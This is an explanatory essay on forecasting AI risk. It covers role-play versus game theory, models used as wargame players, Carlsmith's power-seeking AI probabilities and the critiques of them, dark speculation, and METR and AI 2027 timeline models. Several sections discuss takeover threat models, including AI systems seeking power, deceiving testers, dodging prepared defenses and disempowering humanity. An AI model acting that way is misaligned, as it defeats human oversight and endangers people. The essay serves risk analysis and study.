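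| Nurses and managers dispute pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Unaided judgment was barely better than picking at random. The game theorists did better on average, but only because of the drug company case, in which the board made its decision without facing an opponent. For the five conflicts in which the parties interacted, *Role Play Works* reports average accuracy of 28% for game theorists, 27% for unaided judgment and 61% for role-play.

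Green attributes the success of role-play to its realism. A role changes how people see the evidence. He cites an earlier experiment in which people read the same material about a legal dispute after learning which side they would represent, and the two sides disagreed about what a fair judgment would be. A student who has just argued for the nurses for half an hour has some idea of what their union negotiator will refuse, while a detached expert may know only that she will feel cheated.

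### Was the test fair to game theory?

Only 21 of the 558 game theorists whom Green contacted made forecasts. Most of those who declined said they were too busy, but six thought it was inappropriate to apply game theory to such problems. The 21 who made forecasts may have used little game theory themselves, since economics students who read their explanations gave them an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying it. Green replied that he wanted to know what game theorists do when someone brings them a practical problem. If they set their theory aside, he argued, this suggests they didn't find it useful or thought it too much trouble.

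The economist Herbert Gintis told Green that predicting decisions in individual conflicts is "not what game theory is good at". This is a reasonable defense of the theory, and it also limits what to expect from the race models. They can explain why a lead makes safety easier or why a worse catastrophe might not deter anyone, but they are much less suited to predicting what China would do after a particular American announcement.

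J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher who had collected much of the role-play data, argued in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* that biases in the test's design favored the game theorists and that their advantage over unaided judgment might be an illusion. He was not a neutral judge, since his own work was part of the comparison, but later results supported him. For a second study, Green added three conflicts of the types that game theorists said they preferred. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Green (2004) reported that across eight conflicts, game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using their own judgment 32%, and role-players 62%.

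Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds structured analogies, a method in which people systematically compare a conflict with similar past ones. Their forecasts were right 45% of the time. Expertise didn't appear to improve accuracy, although experts had expected it to.

These findings give planners a good reason to act out a negotiation instead of asking a specialist how it will go, but they don't show that a four-hour AI game is a reliable forecast. Green's participants started from an accurate description of a real situation and chose one decision from a short list. Players in an AI game start from an imagined situation and make dozens of decisions, so the whole sequence, like a detailed story, is very unlikely to be right.

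In Green's first study, at least ten groups acted out each of six conflicts. In five of them, more than half of the groups reached the same decision as the real parties. Designers of AI games could likewise give one decision, such as whether to pause after a leaked warning, to twenty separate groups. They would learn less about how a whole crisis might unfold, but more about that decision.

### Language models as players

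Running a game with twenty groups of officials is expensive, while a language model can play the same game thousands of times in an afternoon. But the result may depend on which model plays. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests models on safety problems structured as classic games. In one of them, a defense minister must choose between a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons and faster development. Grok 4.1 Fast chose faster development, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. A planner who simulated this arms race with only one of the two models could mistake that model's tendencies for evidence about how states behave.

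Using several models helps only if they vary in the way people do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used the same kind of race between safe and unsafe companies and found that leading models tended toward extreme policies, while people's choices varied more. This matters because a minority can start a race. If 20% of human executives would cut corners in some situation and a model never does, a simulation in which that model plays every company will never show a company cutting corners in that situation.

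The people in that comparison were not necessarily experts, but in a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, 214 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The researchers then had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed on particular actions, and could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices, and the discussions it wrote between teammates were unrealistically harmonious. Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at staying in character. If they aren't, they will be less useful for predicting conflicts such as a strike, because Green's students were probably accurate because they stayed in character and didn't have a nurse give in as soon as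 management asked.

Researchers could find out by repeating Green's experiment with models in place of students. They would need new conflicts, because Green published the outcomes of his, and those outcomes are probably in the models' training data.

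## Putting probabilities on imagined events

How much a government should spend on the dangers in these scenarios and games depends partly on how likely those dangers are. There are no past cases to count, so analysts have tried other ways to estimate the probabilities. Some split a scenario into steps, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. A newer proposal is to write many scenarios and ask professionals who price disaster risk how often each kind would happen and what it would cost.

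### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt at multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization. Extinction is the obvious example, but permanent loss of control might also qualify.

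His argument is about "APS systems", which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They understand, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability below assumes all the earlier premises are true. The last two columns give the final probability if only that premise's probability were ten points lower or higher.

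| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's figure | Answer if 10 points lower | Answer if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
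| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

The six figures multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. He gives the third premise only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the systems are actively deceiving people. He gives the fifth 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times that of Hurricane Katrina, would still be very far from the end of human control. He does think a world that had allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

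Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how much its conclusion changes. No single ten-point change matters much here, but changes in the same direction compound. Raising each of the first five premises by ten points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Few people can tell whether they think something is 40% or 50% likely, so a careful reader who accepts all of Carlsmith's arguments could end up with either answer.

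When Carlsmith tested low and high figures for the premises, his estimates ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Slightly higher figures for several premises would be enough to explain this doubling.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

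Some critics think the method itself produces answers that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes his favorite example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which made Trump's chance of winning at most about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's figures, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of the nomination at 75%.

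But passing one stage is evidence about the next. An analyst in 2015 might have thought there was a 20% chance that Trump's support was solid, in which case he would have a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that it was soft, in which case he would have a 40% chance. Before the race, she would give him a 50% chance of passing any given stage, as Silver did. Yet her probability that he passes all six would be 11%, not 1.6%, because if he passed the early stages, his support would probably be solid. After four successes, she would give him a 72% chance of passing the last two, close to the market odds.

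Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one takes account of the earlier steps, as Carlsmith's are meant to. But it is hard to imagine four surprises and revise one's beliefs as much as four real ones would require. To estimate the probability of his fifth premise, a forecaster has to picture a world where companies deployed dangerous systems, warnings failed to stop them and the damage passed a trillion dollars. People in that world would have learned something discouraging about their institutions, and a forecaster in 2021 may not have fully allowed for that.

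Yudkowsky has two further complaints, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One is that forecasters leave out alternative routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his figure a lower bound. For example, a laboratory might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

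The other complaint is that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, so anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing more steps. If a forecaster never goes above 90%, an event that requires 20 near-certain steps gets at most about 12%. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak check, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

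Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, that he saw only one plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to update enough on imagined successes, but he defended the method in general. He said businesses use it all the time to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and that it works better for them than guessing the total.

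Kaufman's business example is less helpful than he suggests, because a shop can watch thousands of customers go through each step, while a forecaster of AI takeover has no past cases to observe. He is more convincing when he says that two failures, even embarrassing ones, can't show whether the method usually helps.

Judging a claim without splitting it up can also lead to errors, because it can hide how many things have to happen, as Carlsmith pointed out in a discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. The experiments on the conjunction fallacy found that people who judge a vivid story as a whole tend to overrate its probability. Listing alternative routes can inflate an estimate too, an error described in another forum post, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. Someone who thinks of ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe,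 and is unwilling to put any of them below 5%, will conclude that the chance of at least one is 40% or more. Tetlock's experts made much the same mistake when they unpacked broad possibilities into scenarios. A forecaster can check for both errors by also estimating the total directly and asking why the two answers differ.

### What the steps reveal about disagreements

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The superforecasters' median estimates in May 2023 were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but the superforecasters put the probability that all six premises were true at 1%.

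The gap fits Yudkowsky's complaint. Alternative routes can't explain it, because both numbers are for the same six premises. The gap could also come from multiplying medians. Suppose three forecasters consider two steps. One gives them 20% and 80%, another gives them 80% and 20%, and the third gives each step 20%. The median for each step is 20%, so the product of the medians is 4%, but two of the three forecasters put the chance of both steps happening at 16%.

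The estimates for individual premises are more informative than either total. The superforecasters thought it twice as likely as Carlsmith did that the first three premises would all hold: APS systems would arrive, companies would want them, and safe ones would be much harder to build. But their figures for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, while his multiply to 25%. They seem to expect people to notice dangerous systems and stop them.

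Part of this difference comes from how each side judges humanity's permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks it would almost certainly be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters put the probability at 40%. He regards this as largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record gives them no special authority. The wording of questions also matters. The same group gave APS systems an 80% chance of existing by 2070, but gave AGI only 40%. The definitions differ, so the estimates don't contradict each other, but the gap is large for two ideas that most readers would confuse.

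Carlsmith lowered his confidence only a little. He found few of the written arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away.

The researcher Nate Soares worked from the three-premise version. In his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he put the premises at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even this was probably too low. His total is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Very little of the gap comes from their estimates of when APS systems will arrive (85% against 65%). Most of it comes from whether misaligned systems, once deployed, would go on to disempower humanity, which Soares puts at 95% and Carlsmith at 20%. Soares expects a sufficiently capable system to find some decisive technology, such as tiny machines that spread unnoticed and kill everyone at once. Carlsmith doubts that abilities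 would jump so suddenly, and notes that the first airplanes flew only hundreds of feet. It would be more productive to debate whether a system could suddenly gain such a decisive ability than to debate the totals of 5% and 77%.

### Averages and typical cases

When a forecaster is very unsure about every step in a chain of events, her average probability for the whole chain can be much higher than the true figure is likely to be. Suppose there are four steps, each with a probability of either 10% or 90%, and she has no idea which. Her average for each step is 50%, so her average for the whole chain is about 6%. Yet the true figure is below 1% in 11 of the 16 possible combinations. The average is high because of the one combination in which all four steps are 90%, which gives the chain a 66% chance.

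In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, Alex Bates gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but he thought averages mislead when the uncertainty is this large. He preferred to say that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

A government that must act before it learns which combination of probabilities is correct should use the average and should not worry less because of this spread. Similarly, a passenger who hears that one of ten identical planes has a bomb on board should treat his own flight as 10% likely to explode. The spread mainly strengthens the case for research, since finding out that even one step has a probability of 10% would greatly lower the estimate of the overall danger.

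### Dark speculation

All of these estimates begin with a catastrophe that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start from the worry that nobody may have thought of the worst ones. They sort catastrophic events into three classes: observed, imagined but not observed, and not yet imagined. Analysts can't estimate the risk of events in the last class, so the researchers want institutions that keep imagining new ones.

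In each round, a team of writers produces a detailed account of one catastrophe, including who did what and which details made the damage worse. A separate group of insurance underwriters then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency combines these estimates with those for real events, publishes the result and commissions another story. The writers should include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, because that shows a government where it could intervene.

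American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, insurers have to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium, which a light wind carries northeast. With this much detail, an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers downwind.

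But the Atlanta exercise covers only the losses from the bomb, not its probability, which is harder to estimate. An insurer's records contain detailed information about office buildings in Atlanta but almost nothing about terrorists' plans. Dark speculation requires underwriters to estimate both losses and probability, so the precedent supports only half of the proposal. The underwriters also have to price a whole class of events, such as radioactive bombs in American cities, not just the one in the story.

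Carpenter and colleagues keep writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be skeptical. Someone who has spent a month working out how an attack could succeed will find the attack easy to believe in. An underwriter who only receives the story can admire it and still estimate that such an attack would happen once in ten thousand years.

### What an estimate from history leaves out

The paper's basic formula comes from insurance:

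X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, so a decade without one doesn't change the risk for the next year. The expected loss per year is then the average number of catastrophes per year multiplied by the average loss per catastrophe.

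To see what speculation adds, take one kind of event that has happened and three that writers have only imagined. The figures are invented.

| Event | Class | Average frequency | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large fraud using AI | Observed | Every 5 years | $2 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Automated attack on hospitals | Imagined | Every 50 years | $30 billion | $0.6 billion |
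| AI agents disable a power grid | Imagined | Every 100 years | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI | Imagined | Every 1,000 years | $2 trillion | $2 billion |

An analyst who uses only history expects to lose $0.4 billion a year, a tenth of the $4 billion she would expect if she included the imagined events. She also greatly underestimates how much losses vary, which matters to anyone deciding how much money to hold in reserve. If every event costs exactly its average, the standard deviation of a year's losses is about $0.9 billion on her figures and $64 billion with the imagined events included. She will probably not discover these errors from experience soon, because there is a 73% chance that none of the three imagined events happens in the next ten years.

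The paper allows that an analyst may learn of some of these dangers informally, perhaps from novels or the news. If she accounts for a quarter of the imagined risk, her estimate rises to $1.3 billion but still misses $2.7 billion.

Half of the $4 billion comes from the pandemic, though, and underwriters would know least about its frequency. If they estimate one such pandemic in 10,000 years instead of one in 1,000, the total falls to $2.2 billion. If they estimate one in 100 years, it rises to $22 billion. Anyone who uses such a total should therefore look first at the rarest and worst event on the list.

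### What the model proves

Carpenter and colleagues prove that an analyst who doesn't speculate will underestimate losses and how much they vary, compared with the estimate from their own process. This follows almost directly from how they set up the comparison. If the process adds imagined losses to observed ones, and the analyst leaves some of them out, her total has to be lower. But her estimate isn't necessarily less accurate. If the underwriters overestimate the danger of a pandemic by a factor of fifty, she might get closer to the truth by ignoring it.

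The paper rules out much of this problem by assuming that the underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. It separately considers the case where writers and underwriters are all too anxious. They could persuade a regulator to ban or delay a technology that was safe enough, and an analyst who had never heard their stories would do better. Separating the two groups helps only if the underwriters are more levelheaded than the writers, which depends on whom the agency hires.

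Other results are modest and plausible. Speculation is most valuable in the early rounds, and less valuable if ordinary analysts are learning to notice the same dangers anyway. The agency should continue as long as the next round is worth more than it costs. This rule is hard to apply because the value of the next round depends on a catastrophe nobody has thought of yet.

The model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may cluster, as when several groups exploit the same newly discovered weakness, and that a failed power grid can bring down financial markets. Criminals could also read the published scenarios, and a misaligned AI system might avoid the attacks that people had prepared for and choose one they hadn't imagined. The agency might therefore have to keep some scenarios secret.

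Nobody has yet run the process on AI risks and compared its estimates with later events. The researchers say trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useless. An agency could begin with AI-assisted fraud and hacking, which are common enough that the underwriters' estimates could be checked against a few years of claims. Accurate estimates there would be encouraging, but they would be only weak evidence that the underwriters' estimates for a pandemic were accurate too.

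### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. In the subtitle, they accuse forecasters of laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification".

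Their objection covers rare, unique or distant events in any system that isn't purely physical. An astronomer can calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth without having seen it happen before, because she knows the laws that govern its path. Nobody has comparable laws for how companies and governments will respond to dangerous AI. Data on past harm doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

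Carlsmith would agree with much of this. He asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly" and mentions that most of his friends and colleagues already worry about AI. He published the numbers anyway because he thought a phrase like "significant risk" would be worse. Two officials can both accept that phrase when one means 1% and the other means 50%. But the danger Narayanan and Kapoor describe is still real, because a minister is likely to hear "5%" without the pages of caveats around it.

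In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus argues that probabilities complement scenarios and other qualitative tools, and that they make forecasters accountable because others can track who has been right about AI progress. Tracking accuracy works well for questions that will be settled in a year or two, but much less well for Carlsmith's estimate, which nobody can score until 2070 unless the catastrophe happens earlier.

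Aryeh Englander gave a better reply in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter's earlier name. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that policies restricting AI were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of alien invasion raises the same problem. Governments ignore the possibility because officials think it extremely unlikely, although there are no past invasions on record from which to calculate a frequency.

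Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk turns out to be low, which is good advice where such policies exist. Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents is a small burden and would help to catch ordinary fraud, so it is worth doing whether the superforecasters' 1% or Soares's 77% is closer to the truth. The case for a ten-year worldwide pause depends more on the estimate, because most people would accept the loss of new medicines and economic growth if the risk were 77%, but many would not if it were 1%. Officials deciding on a pause therefore have to consider how likely a catastrophe is, but they could spend less time on the total and more on Carlsmith's fifth premise, that humanity would permanently lose control if AI systems seeking power had already done a trillion dollars of damage. He puts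 the chance of this at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%. The difference depends largely on how well governments would respond, which officials know more about than most forecasters do.

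## Models of when capabilities will arrive

Carlsmith's first premise is that powerful AI systems will arrive by 2070, but many decisions depend on a more precise date. For example, a government has time to train new inspectors if it expects AI to automate AI research in 2045, but not if it expects this by 2028. Timeline models estimate such dates. A forecaster picks a quantity that has grown steadily, decides how much of it a capability requires, and calculates when the trend will reach that amount. Forecasters have changed the quantity several times since 2020, but they still have to guess the required amount.

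### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when someone could afford it.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, so Ajeya Cotra used biology as a guide in her 2020 draft report, "Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors". She estimated that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so growing up takes about 10^24 operations. At the other extreme, evolution might have used about 10^41, counting the nervous systems of all our ancestors.

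Cotra put most of her probability on estimates between these, which assume an artificial neural network somewhat larger than a brain. The computation needed to train it depends on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. For example, a network that performs 10^16 operations a second and needs 10^14 practice attempts would use 10^30 operations if each attempt lasted a second, but 10^33 if each took 17 minutes.

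She then estimated when someone could pay for this. She assumed the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. The budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of a large country's economic output. Weighting all the biological estimates gave about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

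Cotra's report was right that more computation would keep producing more capable systems and that companies would pay for it. In a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander mainly blamed the report's assumption about algorithms for its late predicted date. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the computation a language model needs about every eight months. Suppose a system needs ten million times more computation than anyone can afford. Under Cotra's assumptions about prices and budgets, closing that gap takes about 18 years if better algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half years, but less than ten if they halve it every eight months.

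Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that one reveals little about the other. The huge range of Cotra's estimates supports his objection, and so does GPT-4. It probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, which exceeds her estimate based on the computation in a human upbringing, yet its release in 2023 did not transform the economy. However, Cotra had given that estimate only 5% of the weight, and her error about algorithms had nothing to do with brains.

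By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040. She now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She was commenting on one line of evidence, not giving a new median, but the date it implies is much earlier than 2052.

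### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gave forecasters a more direct measure of AI's abilities, the time horizon, which they can extrapolate. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, or estimate the times, and then have AI systems attempt the same tasks.

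METR combined three tests because no single one was both easy enough for the AI of 2019 and hard enough for the AI of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the easiest 66 tasks take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, while the hardest include research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each system's successes and failures. In a simple version, the odds that the system completes a task are

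(h / t)^k

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% horizon, and k is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and k is 1. The odds on a 12-hour task are then even. On a 3-hour task they are 4 to 1, a success rate of 80%, so the system's 80% horizon is 3 hours. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system can be trusted with a day's work, and it has nothing to do with how long the system itself takes.

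The human completion times used to measure time horizons are a weak point, because they come only from people who finished the task. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host Daniel Filan imagines tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, and that take that person an hour. An AI system that succeeded at 30% of them would be far better at them than almost everyone, yet its 50% horizon would be less than an hour.

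### From 12 hours to a month of work

METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Reaching a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, would take 3.8 more doublings from 12 hours. When AI gets there depends on how fast the horizon doubles.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 340 days | January 2027 |
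| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 500 days | June 2027 |
| 207 days | Close to the average since 2019 | 790 days | Spring 2028 |

All three dates depend on the starting point being right. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. At 89 days per doubling, the wait would be about 120 days if the true figure was 66 hours and 450 days if it was 5. The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR can't find the limit of a system's ability without tasks that the system usually fails.

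In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. It has since added much longer tasks. Its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the second half of its title. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

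If a working week is 40 hours, this fits the projections fairly well. By September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, a horizon that started at 12 hours would have grown to about 62 hours at the fastest rate in the table and 37 hours at the middle one. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach a month of work in April 2027. The comparison is only rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

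### Tests and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from METR's results about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were too similar to its own researchers. He also cites differences METR acknowledges between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, none involves working with or against anyone else, and few have penalties for mistakes.

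METR's November update addresses part of this criticism by including work that requires judgment. In one task, AI systems designed new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This matters for timelines because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running, and nobody can check such a decision automatically.

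Data from inside AI companies shows an even larger gap. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. By his calculation, extrapolating METR's trend would predict task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

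Part of this gap comes from how each side measures time. METR uses the pace of a generally skilled programmer, while an expert in the relevant field could be up to ten times as fast. Employees may also hand over harder work as AI improves, which would hold down its success rate. But Naam found that the horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than in the forecasts, and the difference in how time is measured would not explain the slower growth.

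The horizon is much longer on other work than on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy and inexpensive to check. A forecaster who extrapolates a horizon therefore has to decide which kind of work AI research most resembles.

### AI 2027's timeline model

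The timeline model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 estimated when AI would become a superhuman coder. One version extrapolated METR's time horizon. Its inputs included the current horizon, its doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and how far a company's private systems were ahead of its public ones. The model used a range for most inputs. It drew a value from each, calculated a date, and repeated this thousands of times to produce a distribution of dates.

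They also had to choose the shape of the trend. On AXRP, Lifland said he gave 45% to exponential growth, where every doubling takes the same amount of time, 45% to faster growth, where each doubling is shorter than the last, and 10% to slower growth. He thought faster growth was probably right, but he didn't know of much evidence for it and many people disagreed, so he gave it the same weight as exponential growth.

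He expects faster growth mainly because AI should eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length. Its success rate would then never fall to 50%, however long the task, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the doublings have to speed up. He also thinks that long tasks have more in common than short ones. An AI that can do a 100-year project can already plan and correct its mistakes, so it needs to learn little more for a 500-year project, while going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many separate skills.

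Suppose the horizon's first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. Growing from 1 hour to 167 hours takes about 22 months, compared with 30 if every doubling takes four months.

The forecast's contributors disagreed about when superhuman coders would arrive. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that co-wrote the forecast, expected this to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected.

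### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, after going through the equations and the code. The most important criticism was that the shrinking doublings force the horizon to infinity within a few years, so AI's current abilities hardly affect the forecast date, though they should matter more. In the example above, cutting AI's starting horizon a thousandfold, from an hour to 3.6 seconds, adds 40 months with steady doublings but only 12 with shrinking ones.

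Lifland's argument about infinite horizons is a partial answer. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, a curve that goes to infinity is not absurd. But the argument is no reason to expect the curve to reach infinity in 2027 rather than 2053, a year Filan suggested. Lifland called this perhaps the biggest limitation of using time horizons. In the later model, he gives a 90% probability to growth that is faster than exponential, but he is very uncertain how much faster. In one mild case, each doubling needs 99% as much additional input as the one before, so the curve looks almost exponential for many years.

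titotal also complained that the faster curve fitted past data poorly and that several other curves, with very different futures, fitted just as well. Lifland gives past data only a little weight here. His belief that growth will speed up doesn't come from that data, so he thought it might be "a bit cheating" to tune the curve to it. This is candid, but it means that a few more years of steady doublings would do little to change his mind.

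titotal also criticized the model's assumption that the help researchers get from AI, before it can do all their coding, would grow along a simple curve. titotal ran the curve backwards and found that it implied a history of AI progress that didn't match the forecasters' other estimates. For the model's second version, the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, to predict when AI would master it. titotal found that the simulation instead used dates they had chosen themselves. A graph they had shared to illustrate the forecast also did not come from the model.

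Lifland replied the same month. He accepted that the graph and parts of the written description were misleading and corrected them, but he defended the model as useful despite its faults. He had never fully relied on it. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but his own was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes that nobody had found yet. In August 2026 he said that 2030 looked closer to right.

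The complaint about RE-Bench is probably the most useful one for readers of *AI 2027*. They could not easily tell whether a date came from a fitted curve or somebody had chosen it, and a fitted curve looks more like evidence than a chosen date, which looks like an opinion.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The new model predicts when a company will have an automated coder, meaning AI that can fully take over its coding work. AI meets this standard if the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

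The model tracks effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. Cotra combined the same trends in 2020 but used brains to estimate how much compute would be required. The AI Futures Project instead estimates how much effective compute it would take to reach the time horizon of an automated coder.

Using effective compute instead of calendar time lets the model forecast slower progress as well as faster progress. Lifland points out that companies can't keep increasing their spending and research staff at current rates into the 2030s. If AI hasn't automated much research by then, progress should slow. If it has, progress should accelerate under the model's equations for research feedback.

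Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved later during 2025, for two main reasons. In the new model, AI speeds up research less than in the old one until it can do all the coding, and titotal had found this part of the old model inconsistent. Events were also running behind *AI 2027*, at about 65% of its pace by one later count. At the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

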